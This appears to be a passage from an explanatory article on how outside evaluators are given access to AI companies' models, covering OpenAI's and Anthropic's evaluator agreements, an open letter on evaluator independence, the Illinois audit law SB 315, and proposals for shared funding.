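All three dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to, since Altman had already promised it. The three have personal reasons to be critical, but people without such reasons reached similar conclusions.

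Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but thought their access was nothing like an employee's because the projects are short, the evaluators cannot use Slack and OpenAI limits whom they can meet. He added that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest to doing so. Mother Jones was harsher and objected that OpenAI could give each evaluator different terms. The article discloses that Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

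OpenAI defends this as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that evaluators would use some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's own researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the announcement cites OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

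The pilots probably satisfy the accord, which asked for very little. They don't provide "employee-like access" in the ordinary sense, since most employees can talk to a colleague without asking permission. But they are a large improvement on testing a finished model a few days before its release. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 100 working weeks between them, compared with less than four for the Hugging Face investigation.

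Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own promise, at least with METR. Six METR evaluators have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. But this is only one of Anthropic's agreements, and Anthropic chose which evaluator would get this access.

### Proposals for greater independence

In September more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about embedded evaluators. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatories. They say that, at a minimum, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on its findings. They also ask for evaluators to have broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

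Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the letter's rule on other business. METR meets all of the letter's conditions about money. Apollo's and Goodfire's fees are harder to judge, because the letter bans only payment that depends on findings. A fixed fee is allowed even if the company would never hire a critical evaluator again. The letter would be stronger if it also required contracts long enough to continue after an unwelcome report.

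Anthropic proposes a shared fund for the long term, which would deal with that weakness if companies paid into it and somebody else chose the evaluators. It would resemble the central pool in Gujarat, and it could pay other evaluators to repeat a sample of the work. If the companies ran the fund, they might jointly prefer lenient evaluators. A government fund could expose evaluators to the kind of political pressure CAISI faced. Neither fund would by itself oblige a company to show an evaluator anything.

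Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require independent audits from 2028. Its supporters included AVERI, an auditing research organisation that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI has defined four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to unpublished information.

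The law should reduce companies' power over auditors as a group, because a company that must have an audit can't refuse every auditor. It may protect individual auditors less, because companies that can choose among several can still replace a strict one with a lenient one, as factories could in Gujarat. A good audit law would therefore specify who appoints the auditor, what the company must disclose and who receives the report. The Pentagon testing office's statute is a useful model for the last provision.

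Secrecy is a less convincing objection to such laws than it used to be, because technical methods can protect the confidential material of both companies and evaluators. Google DeepMind researchers, for example, have described an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's test questions. Evaluators need this protection because a company that knew the questions could train its model to answer them.

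Legislation will still be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the meeting of AI and politics to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where two hobbits try to rouse a tree that takes a day to say hello. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will end well before the Illinois requirement begins, and OpenAI can then decide whether to invite Apollo back.
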